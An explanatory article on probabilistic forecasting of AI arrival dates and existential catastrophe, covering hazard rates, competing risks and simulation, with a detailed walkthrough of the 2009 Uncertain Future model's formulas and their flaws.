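# Probabilistic models of when technologies arrive and how likely existential catastrophe is

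## What a probabilistic world model is and how it handles dates and dangers

A probabilistic world model is a set of linked uncertain quantities that together give probabilities for future events and their dates. The quantities might include the price of computing power in 2040, the amount of computation needed for human-level AI, and the yearly chance of a nuclear war. The user assigns probabilities to a range of values for each quantity, and a computer calculates what they jointly imply. Forecasters have built such models mainly for advanced AI and for disasters that could end or cripple civilization. An early public example was The Uncertain Future, a 2009 web application.

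The alternative is to tell a story about the future. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), who made that application, complained in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* that the best-known futurists each worked out a single scenario, and that people, including experts, put too much confidence in specific scenarios that are easy to picture. Such confidence is easily misplaced, because a story with five independent steps, each 80% likely, has only a 33% chance of coming true. They also reported that for many users, the "mainline" scenario turned out to have less than half of the total probability by their own estimates.

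### From a single year to a distribution

The forecast "AI in 2040" leaves out how uncertain the date is. One person who makes it may be confident of a date between 2037 and 2043, while another would be unsurprised by 2029 or 2090, and the two should plan quite differently. A distribution over arrival dates includes this uncertainty by assigning a probability to each year in which a stated technology might first exist. Adding up the probabilities from the present through a given year gives the cumulative distribution, which is the chance that the technology has arrived by that year.

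Forecasters usually build a probability curve from a few points, because people don't have a full curve in mind. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how this works in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. The analysts then fitted a continuous curve to each person's points and combined the curves, and both steps required judgment.

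Most distributions over arrival dates are lopsided. A technology that does not exist yet cannot arrive before today, but it can arrive very late, so the curve rises quickly and then trails off in a long right tail. Modelers often describe such cases with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a lognormal arises when many independent factors multiply, rather than add up as they do in a bell curve. It therefore suits quantities whose estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

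Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster uses a lognormal distribution for the wait until some AI milestone, with a median of 14 years and a standard deviation of 0.8 in the natural logarithm. The usual summaries of that one belief fall in quite different years:

| Summary | Year | Chance of arrival by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10th percentile | 2031 | 10% |
| Mode | 2033 | 21% |
| Median | 2040 | 50% |
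| Mean | 2045 | 66% |
| 90th percentile | 2065 | 90% |

The mode is the peak of the curve, the most likely year. The median splits the probability in half. The mean is the average of all possible dates weighted by their probability, and the long right tail makes it later. A forecaster who says that 2033 is the most likely year can therefore consistently believe that the technology will probably not exist by 2033, or even by 2039. More uncertainty pushes the three further apart. If the mode stays at 2033 and the standard deviation rises from 0.8 to 1, the median moves to 2046.

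Some forecasters also assign some probability to the technology never arriving. However small that probability is, the mean arrival date then has no finite value, which is one reason they prefer to quote medians. In the example, a 10% chance of "never" moves the median only from 2040 to 2041.

Confusion between mode and median has had practical consequences. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about the scenario AI 2027, its co-author Eli Lifland said the writers had tried to describe what they thought most likely, but granted that for dates one could debate whether that means the median or the mode. When the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later published new dates, several newspapers reported the change incorrectly. In its correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group conceded that it had not displayed its old medians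 or its new mode very prominently.

### Dangers as hazard rates

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition includes the second because some outcomes other than extinction are of similar magnitude. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) gives the examples of a nuclear war after which advanced civilization never re-emerges, and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in misery. Permanence is hard to model because, as Greaves points out, someone living just after such a takeover could not be certain that it would last. Many models avoid this problem by counting a broader class of disasters. The Uncertain Future, for example, included disasters that set civilization back by decades or centuries as well as those that end it. The "probability of catastrophe"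 from such a model should normally be higher than the probability of an existential catastrophe.

Whatever the definition, a model must specify how the danger is spread over time. The standard tool is the hazard rate, h(t), which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025), a paper on the statistics of falls, points out that the hazard is a rate and not a probability. Unlike a probability, it can therefore be greater than 1. At a hazard of 2 per year, for example, the event usually happens within months.

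To get from the rate to a probability, cut the period into short slices of length Δt. The chance of getting through one slice without the event is about 1 − h(t)Δt, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of these numbers. As the slices shrink, the product becomes

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

where S(t) is the survival probability, the chance that the event has not happened by time t. The integral is the cumulative hazard, H, and the chance that the event has happened is 1 − e^(−H). Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a small example. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means a probability of about 11%. The small shortfall from 12% is there because the event can happen only once.

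Over a century, the risk can fall well short of the sum of the annual hazards. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year gives a 9.5% risk per century, 0.5% a year gives 39%, and 1% a year gives 63% rather than 100%. The hazard can also change over time. Twenty years at 0.5% followed by eighty at 0.1% add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.18, which gives a 16% risk for the century.

The survival formula can also be used to turn a record of survival into an upper limit on the hazard. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to conclude that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 0.1% per century. At a constant 1 in 14,000, our species would have had less than a one-in-a-million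 chance of surviving this long. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 10%. There is no comparable record for nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or advanced AI, so estimates of their hazard rates rely on judgment and theory, and they differ enormously.

### When one event can prevent another

A nuclear war in 2035 could prevent an AI that would otherwise have arrived in 2040. Medical statisticians have long dealt with the same problem, which they call competing events (or competing risks). The first event to happen prevents or changes the others, as when a patient dies of cancer and so can no longer die of a heart attack.

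A common mistake is to estimate the chance of each event as though the others could not happen. Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, measure the resulting error using data on patients admitted to Ontario hospitals with heart failure. The estimated chance of dying of cardiovascular disease within five years was 43.0% when other causes of death were ignored and 36.8% when they were accounted for. The simpler method overestimates this chance even when the competing causes are independent, because it describes an imaginary population in which people can die of nothing else.

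For AI and catastrophe, let f(t) be the probability density of AI's arrival date in a world without catastrophes, and let S_c(t) be the chance that no catastrophe has happened by time t. If the two are independent, the chance that AI comes first is

P(AI first) = ∫₀^∞ f(t) S_c(t) dt

In words: take each possible arrival date, multiply its probability by the chance that civilization gets that far undisturbed, and add up the results.

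The calculation is easiest when both hazards are constant. If AI arrives at a rate of 3% a year and catastrophe at 0.5% a year, then f(t) = 0.03e^(−0.03t) and S_c(t) = e^(−0.005t), and the integral is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.005). Each event's probability of coming first is its share of the total hazard, which is about 86% for AI and 14% for catastrophe.

Over a limited period, it is also possible that neither happens. Within 50 years, the same rates give a 71% chance that AI comes first, a 12% chance that catastrophe does, and a 17% chance of neither. A forecaster who ignored catastrophe would put the chance of AI within 50 years at 78%, repeating the heart-failure mistake. Less obviously, adding catastrophe to the model makes AI's arrival earlier in the futures where AI comes first. At 3% a year, the median wait for AI is 23 years if there are no catastrophes, but 20 years in those futures, because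 catastrophe has more time to prevent a late arrival than an early one.

The same reasoning extends to any number of dangers. *Cause-specific hazards of antiretroviral therapy programmatic adherence, defaulting and mortality*, an analysis of HIV patients, gives the general formula. The chance that event k happens first, and by time t, is ∫₀ᵗ S(u)h_k(u) du, where h_k is the hazard of event k and S(u) = exp(−ΣH_k(u)) is the chance that none of the events has happened by time u.

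### Simulation, correlation and sensitivity

Outside the constant case, these integrals soon become too hard to solve by hand, and a model with a dozen linked quantities has no simple formula. Modelers therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their distributions and counting the outcomes. The method is also common outside AI. According to UK government guidance on discounting, the Stern Review of the economics of climate change used it to weigh a large number of possible paths of economic growth.

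A simulation can estimate how likely AI is to arrive before a catastrophe, using the lognormal forecast from earlier, with its median of 2040, and a catastrophe hazard of 0.5% a year. In each run, the computer draws an arrival date for AI from the lognormal distribution and a catastrophe date from the distribution that the hazard implies, then records which comes first. AI comes first in roughly 9,100 of 10,000 runs, so the estimate is 91%. Chance variation in the draws makes that figure uncertain by about a third of a percentage point. More runs reduce this error, but they don't correct a badly chosen median or hazard.

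Much depends on whether the draws are independent. Suppose that the difficulty of a project is the product of two factors, each uncertain by a standard deviation of one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). If the factors are independent, a high draw for one often meets a low draw for the other, and the standard deviation of the product is 1.4 orders of magnitude. If they always rise and fall together, it is 2, and the range that holds 90% of the probability grows from under five orders of magnitude to more than six. The Uncertain Future treated all its inputs as independent, and its makers listed this among the model's inaccuracies. A user who is too optimistic about technology in general will be too optimistic about many inputs at once. Allowing for that would put more probability on very early dates and also on long stagnation. (Correlation can narrow a result too, where two inputs pull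 in opposite directions, but shared optimism or pessimism about progress mostly widens it.)

Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time to see how far the result moves. In the constant case, raising the catastrophe rate from 0.1% to 2% a year, with AI held at 3%, lowers the chance that AI comes first from 97% to 60%. Raising the AI rate from 1% to 10%, with catastrophe held at 0.5%, increases that chance from 67% to 95%. The result deserves little trust as a point estimate because it changes this much with a number nobody has measured, but the analysis does show which number is most worth researching. Changing inputs one at a time misses cases where two of them shift together, and adjusting the numbers can't reveal a danger that the modeler left out.

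### What a probability means for an event that happens once

A 50% chance of heads is easy to interpret because we can toss the coin a thousand times and count the heads. Human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once, if it arrives at all. If probability were only observed frequency, the probability of its arrival by 2040 would be either 0 or 1, and we would learn which by 2040. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that it also affects presidential elections and the Civil War.

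Builders of world models generally take the other main view, that a probability is a degree of belief. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined it through betting. Someone who believes something with probability 0.3 considers 30 cents a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the thing happens. The Uncertain Future adopted this view and defended it with an example. People who cross a road look left and right for cars but do not look up for falling anvils. They have no statistics on anvils, yet they act as if cars were more probable, so they already hold something like probabilities and might as well make them explicit.

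Degrees of belief still have to obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone gives 60% to "AI comes first, by 2050" and 30% to "catastrophe comes first, by 2050", but only 80% to "one or the other happens by 2050". A bettor could sell this person a ticket on each of the first two claims for 90 cents in total, and buy a ticket on the third from them for 80 cents, where each ticket pays $1 if its claim is true. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the bettor keeps 10 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and by the Dutch book theorem, anyone whose betting prices break the laws of probability can be offered one. A computer model avoids this kind of inconsistency automatically because it derives all three numbers from the same runs.

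Betting is an imperfect guide to belief about catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended, although nobody could then have collected the money. The usual fix is to equate a person's degree of belief with the odds they consider fair, whether or not they would ever place the bet.

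Beliefs can also be consistent but wildly mistaken. A further test is calibration, which requires that about one in ten of the things a forecaster gives a 10% chance actually happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, and even then calibration can be a misleading guide to how useful a forecaster is. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated. Another who says 90% before every wet day and 20% before every dry one is less well calibrated but far more useful, because those forecasts distinguish wet days from dry ones.

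A forecast of when AI will arrive can be checked against only one outcome, and that outcome comes late. If one model gives a 20% chance of AI by 2035, another gives 60%, and 2035 passes without it, someone who had trusted both equally should now favor the first by only two to one. Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to test. Ten years without a catastrophe have a 95% probability if the yearly hazard is 0.5% and an 82% probability if it is 2%, so they barely help to distinguish the two rates. If a catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to check the forecasts.

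Forecasters can check a model's intermediate predictions, such as the price of computing power or the scores of AI systems on a test, which come due every few months. The AI Futures Project, for example, based its forecast dates on measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, and in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) it committed to revising those dates regularly as evidence comes in. These checks test only a model's near-term predictions. Even if a model correctly predicts how fast AI improves every quarter, its estimate of the chance that AI then causes a catastrophe remains untested.

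## The Uncertain Future, 2009: how the model computed a date for human-level AI

Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon, Michael Anissimov, Thomas McCabe and Rolf Nelson built The Uncertain Future for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They presented it in July 2009 at a conference on computing and philosophy in Bellaterra, Spain. Users answered questions about technology and disasters, mostly by adjusting probability curves on a graph, and the program calculated what their answers implied for each year up to 2070.

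Forecasters had already modeled several of the factors separately. Rayhawk and colleagues list studies of chess programs, the economic effects of robots and the future cost of computing power. They wanted a single model in which such factors could affect each other over time and the uncertainty about each carried through to the result.

### Earlier methods and continuous-time Bayes nets

Two established methods came close to this. In trend impact analysis, forecasters fit a curve to historical data, such as the price of computing power, and extend it assuming nothing surprising will happen. They then list events that could change the trend, and estimate how likely each one is, how soon it would take effect and how large its effect would be. A simulation draws these events at random many times to produce a range of forecasts instead of a single line.

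In cross-impact analysis, experts first give each event on a list a probability, then go through the list in pairs and estimate how much one event would raise or lower the probability of the other. A nuclear war, for instance, would make AI by 2050 less likely. In a typical version, a computer takes the events in random order, randomly determines whether each one happens, and adjusts the probabilities of the rest before going on. Pairwise estimates are easy to collect, but they can't show that an event requires two others together. For example, an AI modeled on the brain needs both powerful computers and detailed knowledge of the brain.

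Rayhawk and colleagues considered their approach similar to these two but easier to extend, because it used a more general framework, the continuous-time Bayes net. An ordinary Bayes net is a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows from causes to effects. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes, so the net can represent a joint requirement, such as needing both computers and knowledge of the brain. In the continuous-time version, the quantities can change at any moment, each at a hazard rate that depends on the current state of its causes. The rate for brain-like AI could be zero until both requirements are met, then positive, and zero again after a nuclear war.

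The builders argued that many forecasting methods are special cases or approximations of this framework. They interpreted the curve-fitting and later adjustments in trend impact analysis as a rough form of Bayesian inference about a randomly fluctuating quantity. A common framework would let modelers add a variable or a dataset without rebuilding everything else. They conceded that computational methods for the framework and professional experience with it were still limited.

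The program used little of this framework. Its formulas consist mostly of lognormal curves, products of probabilities and one adjustable clock, and the builders fixed the diagram of causes in advance, so users could change only the numbers. Most of the quantities are random but drawn only once, at the start of each simulated history. This is largely consistent with the framework, because drawing an event's date at the start gives the same distribution as deciding at random each year whether the event happens, with yearly probabilities that match the hazard rate. The hazard rate is f(t)/(1 − F(t)), where F(t) is the chance that the event has happened by time t and f(t) is the corresponding density.

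### Four questions and three stopping points

The user's task was to work out when someone would invent human-level AI. The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* divides this into four parts:

1. Is human-level AI possible in principle?
2. How long will it take under business as usual, with no catastrophe and no technology that makes researchers much smarter?
3. What if a nuclear or other catastrophe interrupts AI research?
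4. What if enhancement of human intelligence speeds the research up?

The builders used "human-level AI" to mean a system with broadly human abilities to solve problems, plan, communicate and pursue goals in complicated surroundings. It could be better than people at some things and worse at others, and it did not have to be conscious or have a sense of humor.

The model runs until one of three things happens: someone creates human-level AI, a catastrophe occurs, or the year reaches 2070. Business as usual therefore means, in part, that no one has created human-level AI. The Uncertain Future treats AI as an end point because people could copy an AI together with everything it had learned, and because AIs might design smarter AIs, which would design smarter ones still. After such a change, the model's other assumptions about the world would no longer hold.

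In the first part of the model, AI is either possible or impossible for all time, and the user enters one number, the probability that it is possible. This number is the upper limit on the calculated probability of brain-like AI. If the user enters 0.9, no amount of hardware or neuroscience can raise that probability above 90%.

### Brain-like AI needs hardware and neuroscience

For the second part, the builders separated two kinds of AI. The first, which they called neuromorphic, is a software model of the human brain, detailed enough to reproduce its general intelligence. Its programmers would copy the brain's features without having to understand how they produce thought. *A5 Math*, one of the application's pages of technical explanation, gives its probability in a year t as a product:

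P(brain-like AI by t) = P(possible) × P(enough hardware by t) × P(enough neuroscience by t)

The model has no separate conditions for money, demand or willingness to build the AI, apart from the budget in the hardware term. In the model, the AI exists once the three conditions hold. The builders called this version highly simplified and later added the other routes and interruptions.

The neuroscience term is a lognormal distribution over the year in which researchers will know enough about the brain. A lognormal needs a zero point before which the event is impossible, and the builders chose 1950, roughly when serious work on AI began. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, the chance of having enough knowledge by year t is

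P(enough neuroscience by t) = Φ((log₁₀(t − 1950) − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve.

The application included ready-made inputs based on published opinions. riceissa (2020) notes in *Instructions for running The Uncertain Future* that anyone can read their values in the source code of the help pages. The input for the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction about brain simulation has a μ of 1.8976 and a σ of 0.04. Since ten to the power of 1.8976 is 79, the median date is 79 years after 1950, in 2029. About two-thirds of the probability lies between 2022 and 2037.

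The choice of zero year affects the late dates. Suppose that in 2009 a user gave a 10% chance of success by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2040. A lognormal counted from 1950 that fits these two points reaches 90% in 2058, while one counted from 2009 reaches 90% in 2069. The user never chose between these two curves. The earlier zero year makes the curve more symmetrical, so a very long wait is less probable.

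The hardware term compares what the best-funded project can buy with what it needs:

computing power per dollar × budget > computing power needed

The budget and the computing power needed are both lognormal, and both stay the same throughout a given history. Dividing the computing power needed by the budget gives a threshold, the computing power per dollar at which the project becomes affordable. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the logarithms of the two quantities, so the threshold is lognormal too. The mean of its logarithm is the difference between the means of those two logarithms, and the variance is the sum of their variances, so the user can be fairly sure of each quantity and still be quite unsure of the threshold.

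Users of the application estimated when Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips, would end. An abrupt end would be unrealistic, so in the model computing power per dollar approaches a ceiling gradually. The user's uncertainty about the end year follows a bell curve, and because growth is exponential, the ceiling follows a lognormal distribution. At one doubling every two years, a five-year error in the end date changes the ceiling by a factor of 5.7, and a ten-year error changes it by a factor of 32.

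### An example for 2030

Suppose a user in 2009 gives AI a 90% chance of being possible and has the following beliefs about hardware. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Quantity | Median | Standard deviation, in powers of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power needed | 10¹⁷ operations per second | 1.5 |
| Budget for hardware | $10 million | 0.5 |
| Computing power per dollar in 2030 | 10¹⁰·⁵ operations per second | 1.2 |

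With each input at its median, the project can buy 10¹⁷·⁵ operations per second, about three times what it needs. If computing power per dollar is also lognormal, the combined standard deviation is √(1.5² + 0.5² + 1.2²), or about two orders of magnitude. The margin of half an order of magnitude is then a quarter of a standard deviation, which gives a 60% chance of enough hardware.

For neuroscience, let the median date be 2037 and σ be 0.08. This gives a 32% chance of enough knowledge by 2030. The answer for brain-like AI is

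0.9 × 0.60 × 0.32 ≈ 0.17

To get a distribution over dates, the program repeats the calculation for every year and draws the results as a curve.

The multiplication is correct only if hardware and neuroscience are independent, and the builders gave a good reason to doubt this. Nobody knows how much detail a working copy of the brain must include. A copy that has to include every neuron would require more computing power and more knowledge of the brain than a coarse one, so a user who learned how much detail is needed would revise both estimates in the same direction.

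At the other extreme, the two could be perfectly correlated, so that hardware is early in exactly those histories in which neuroscience is early. Every history with enough neuroscience by 2030 then also has enough hardware, because the 32% of histories that are most favorable for neuroscience lie inside the 60% that are most favorable for hardware. The probability becomes

0.9 × 0.32 ≈ 0.29

The separate estimates for hardware and neuroscience are the same in both cases. The whole gap of about 12 percentage points comes from the histories with enough neuroscience. Under independence, 40% of them lack the hardware and the program discards those, while under perfect correlation it keeps them all. A correlation of 0.5 between the underlying bell curves gives 0.23, roughly midway between the two results. If hardware and neuroscience were perfectly opposed, they would never both be ready by 2030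 and the answer would be zero, though there is no obvious reason to expect this.

The gap changes over time. In the table, Moore's law slows after 2030, and median computing power per dollar reaches 10¹¹·³ in 2040 and 10¹² in 2070. The other beliefs stay the same.

| Year | Enough hardware | Enough neuroscience | Brain-like AI, independent | Brain-like AI, perfectly correlated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
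| 2030 | 60% | 32% | 17% | 29% |
| 2040 | 74% | 57% | 38% | 52% |
| 2050 | 80% | 78% | 56% | 70% |
| 2060 | 83% | 90% | 67% | 75% |
| 2070 | 84% | 96% | 73% | 76% |

The median date for brain-like AI is about 2046 if the inputs are independent and 2039 if they are perfectly correlated. The choice has little effect on the probability that the AI arrives by 2070, because by then neuroscience is not much of an obstacle in this part of the model and only the hardware condition matters.

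The fixed budget is just as questionable. *How much money will be available for the most well-funded neuromorphic AI projects?*, a help page in the application, includes the view that the leading project would probably have no more than $10 million for computers, since neuroscientists might never take brain simulation seriously. With $1 billion instead, the chance of enough hardware in 2030 rises from 60% to 90%, and the chance of brain-like AI from 17% to 26%. At one doubling every two years, a hundredfold increase in budget is equivalent to 13 years of progress in chips. A user could widen the budget distribution to allow for this, but could not make the budget grow as the technology improved and attracted investors.

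### AI that does not copy the brain

The second kind of AI is one whose designers do not copy the brain's architecture. For this the builders asked for no components at all. The user directly entered a lognormal distribution over arrival dates, again counted from 1950. The program then combined the two kinds, as *A6 Math* explains, with the rule for "one or the other":

P(AI) = P(brain-like) + P(other) − P(brain-like) × P(other)

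The last term subtracts the histories in which both exist, because the first two terms count them twice. If the user gives the other kind a 25% chance of existing by 2030, the total is 0.17 + 0.25 − 0.04, or 38%.

The product in this formula again assumes independence. If the routes to AI are positively correlated, this assumption makes the estimate too high, because the routes tend to fail together and it is less likely that at least one succeeds. The same assumption makes the estimate too low when an outcome needs several positively correlated conditions together. If all the inputs in the example were perfectly correlated, brain-like AI would have a 29% chance by 2030, and the other kind would succeed only in histories where brain-like AI did too. The total would be 29%, lower than the 38% that the program gives.

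The net effect of correlated inputs in a given year depends on how much of the user's probability comes from each route. The program's dates are probably too late for a user who puts nearly all of that probability on brain-like AI, and may well be too early for one who gives both routes similar chances.

A more basic problem comes from the first question, whether AI is possible in principle. If it is impossible, neither kind can ever exist, so the two are not independent. If the user in the example gives the other kind a 70% chance by 2070, the formula combines this with 73% for brain-like AI and returns 92%, although the same user has given a 10% chance that AI is impossible. Combining the routes only within the histories where AI is possible, and then multiplying by 0.9, avoids this and gives 86%. The error is small for early dates and for users who are nearly certain that AI is possible,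 but it makes the result inconsistent with the user's own answers, and consistency is one of the main reasons for using a computer model.

The model also split only the brain-like route into parts, so it was most detailed about the route that turned out to matter less. Today's leading AI systems learn from huge amounts of text and other data, and nobody builds them by copying a brain in detail. They do not fit the builders' description of the other route very well either, since that route was supposed to be guided by a theory of intelligence. But they belong under it, and there the program asked the user only to guess a date, with no questions about computing power, money or anything else.

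### Catastrophe as an interruption

The third part covers disasters that would halt scientific progress. The user gave one estimate for a nuclear war large enough to seriously set back science worldwide, and another for all other such disasters, such as an engineered virus.

*A8 Math* describes how the program turned these estimates into probabilities. For both 2010 and 2070, the user entered a typical yearly rate and a degree of uncertainty about it. The program drew straight lines between the two years, on a logarithmic scale. It then gave each history a level of "disaster-proneness", z, drawn from a standard bell curve. With μ(t) and σ(t) for the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm in year t, the logarithm of the disaster rate is

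μ(t) + zσ(t)

The value of z stays the same throughout a history. If the risk of nuclear war in 2010 is higher than the user expected, the risk in 2070 is also higher than expected, though it may have fallen by then. For each z, the program computed the chance of disaster from the cumulative hazard, then averaged the results over all values of z.

To see the effect of the averaging in a simpler case, suppose the rate of disaster is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8% a year, for an average of 1%. Over 60 years, the chance of disaster is 11% at the lower rate and 66% at the higher one, which averages to 39%. A constant rate of 1% would give 45%, and so would a rate redrawn every year. Uncertainty about a fixed rate lowers the total because, at the higher rate, much of the extra risk falls in years after a disaster has already happened. For the same reason, years without a disaster are evidence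 that the rate is low. After 30 such years, the lower rate is the more likely one, and the average has dropped to 0.8%.

The difference can be large with the wide distributions that the application encouraged. One ready-made input for nuclear war, based on an estimate by Martin Hellman of Stanford, has a median of 1% a year and a 90% range from 0.2% to 5%. This distribution implies a 48% chance of such a war by 2070. Its average is about 1.6% a year, and treating that average as a known constant would give 62%.

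The formula assumes that one disaster doesn't change the chance of the next. A first nuclear war would probably make a second less likely for a while, but this doesn't affect the result, because the model stops at the first war. The program combined nuclear and other disasters with the same rule it used for the two kinds of AI. If nuclear war has a 10% chance by 2030 and other disasters 5%, the chance of at least one is 14.5%. The rule assumes that the two risks are independent, which is questionable here too. International tension could raise the danger from both nuclear and biological weapons, and if the two kinds of disaster tended to occur together, the chance of at least one would be lower than the rule gives.

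Because the model stops at the first disaster, it also leaves out recovery. A war that set science back by 25 years might still leave time for human-level AI before 2070, but the program ends that history on the day of the war.

### Acceleration by smarter researchers

The last part of the question is about people, because the builders thought new technology might produce more capable scientists, who would develop AI sooner. They considered drugs, implants and similar methods together, but described iterated embryo selection in the most detail. In this procedure, which did not exist in 2009, technicians would turn embryonic stem cells into eggs and sperm, fertilize the eggs, read the genes of the resulting embryos and select the best. Cells from the selected embryos would supply the next round of eggs and sperm. A laboratory could complete several generations of selection without waiting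 the usual 16 to 18 years for each generation to grow up.

The program handled the effect with a clock. *A9 Math* uses the example of AI that would have arrived in 2060. If enhanced scientists have produced ten extra years' worth of research by 2050, the AI arrives in 2050. The user's original curve stays the same, and time runs along it faster. The number of research years that pass in calendar year t is

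r(t) = A(t) × [100,000 + Σ B(t − N)E(t − N)] / 100,000

with the sum taken over all N of at least 20. B is the number of future researchers conceived by embryo selection in a given year, and E is how many ordinary scientists each of them can replace. A is the factor by which other forms of enhancement improve everybody's work. The 100,000 is the builders' assumption about the existing number of researchers. With no enhancement, A is 1, the sum is zero and one research year passes per year.

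Users estimated when sequencing a genome would cost $1,000, when scientists could make artificial eggs and sperm, how effective the selected scientists would be, and how widely parents would adopt the procedure. As with disasters, the program drew each uncertain level once and kept it, so if adoption was one standard deviation above the user's expectation in its first year, it remained one standard deviation above in later years.

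The builders set the 20-year minimum because they assumed that nobody under 20 does research, and it makes embryo selection slow to take effect. Suppose that 1,000 such children are conceived every year from 2025, and that each grows up to do the work of five scientists. They have no effect until 2045. In 2050 six yearly groups are at work, equivalent to 30,000 extra researchers, so the clock runs at 1.3 times its normal speed. By the end of that year it has gained only about one year in total. In 2070 it runs at 2.3 times normal speed and has gained nearly 18 years. Even a successful program of embryo selection would therefore leave the chance of AI by 2030 or 2040 unchanged.

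Several of this formula's assumptions probably overstate the effect of enhancement. It assumes that nobody over 20 dies or retires before the model ends, and that new scientists add to the existing number without taking anyone's job. It also assumes that a million researchers working for one year achieve as much as a thousand working for a thousand years, although much research has to wait for earlier results. The clock also speeds up the whole curve for AI, including the part that comes from cheaper hardware, so in effect enhanced scientists improve computer chips at the same accelerated pace, which the user may not have intended.

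In the model, enhancement speeds up AI research but not the risks or enhancement itself, another simplification that the builders said might be inaccurate.

Leaving out the second effect matters little for embryo selection. In the example, the first selected scientists start work in 2045. Even if they improved the procedure within five years, the children who benefited would not turn 20 until 2070, when the model ends. Drugs or implants have no such delay. An early success with them could quickly lead to better ones, and the model leaves this out.

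Leaving out the risks is more serious. At the constant rates used earlier, 3% a year for AI and 0.5% for catastrophe, AI has an 86% chance of coming first. If enhancement doubles only the rate for AI, the chance rises to 92%. If it also doubles the rate of catastrophe, because smarter biologists design dangerous viruses sooner, both events come earlier and the chance returns to 86%. The truth may lie in between, since better scientists do not obviously make nuclear war more likely. If half of the catastrophe rate doubles, AI comes first in 89% of cases. The program in effect makes the most favorable of these assumptions, so a user could conclude that enhancement makes catastrophe less likely to come first only because the program omits the opposing effect.

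### What the final graph measures

The Uncertain Future's *Uncertain Future Math* lists five computed results. They are the probabilities of brain-like AI, of AI of any kind, of a major disaster, of AI after allowing for enhancement, and of a "disruption to civilization". The last of these was the final graph, and *A10 Math* defines it as the chance that either AI or a disaster has happened by a given year:

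P(disruption) = P(AI) + P(disaster) − P(AI) × P(disaster)

In the running example, AI has a 38% chance of arriving by 2030, and disaster has a 14.5% chance of occurring. Enhancement adds essentially nothing by then. Together, these give a 47% chance that business as usual has ended by 2030 and a 53% chance that it continues.

If AI and disaster are independent, this is the right probability that the model has stopped by 2030. But neither this result nor any of the other four shows which of the two stopped it. The 38% for AI is the probability in an imaginary world without disasters. It includes some histories with a disaster in, say, 2018 and AI in 2027, even though the disaster would prevent AI from arriving on schedule.

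The five graphs still put limits on the probability that AI arrives by 2030 and before any catastrophe. It is at least 0.38 × 0.855, or about 32%, which is the probability of AI and no catastrophe by 2030. It is at most 38%, the probability of AI by 2030. The program had all the inputs needed to calculate the exact figure with the formula for competing events, but it did not do so. Users could therefore get a date for AI or catastrophe, whichever came first, but not a date for human-level AI that allowed for catastrophe.

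The model excludes harm caused by AI itself, although its builders thought AI could be disastrous if its goals were, or became, unfriendly to humans. It treats catastrophe only as something that interrupts research, and it stops when AI arrives. The probability of disruption therefore includes both futures in which AI cures diseases and futures in which it kills everyone, while the probability of disaster includes neither. Someone who gave AI a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe would have had to add three or four percentage points, for AI arriving by 2030, to the 14.5% risk from other causes. Researchers began to publish detailed models of the risk from AI only some years later.

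## The Uncertain Future and its audience, 2009–2014

The Uncertain Future was meant to serve as a forecasting tool when experts supplied the estimates and as a teaching tool when users supplied their own. Rayhawk and colleagues described the teaching use as "the Socratic method meets modern probabilistic reasoning". A person who already had opinions about computers, brains and wars would see what those opinions implied together. The developers wrote on the home page that they had kept their own assumptions few and uncontroversial because they wanted the interesting parts of the future to come from the user.

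### Entering beliefs and finding the disagreement

Users entered their beliefs by clicking on a graph. Most curves had an adjustable center and width, which the builders described as the best guess and the uncertainty around it. The builders did not let users skew a curve or set its height year by year, because they thought these options would complicate the model for little gain in realism.

For dates, the "best guess" at the center of the curve was the median, not the most likely year. For one of the wide ready-made inputs, the median is about 2150 and the most likely year is about 2111. A user who took "best guess" to mean the most likely year would have entered a curve decades too early.

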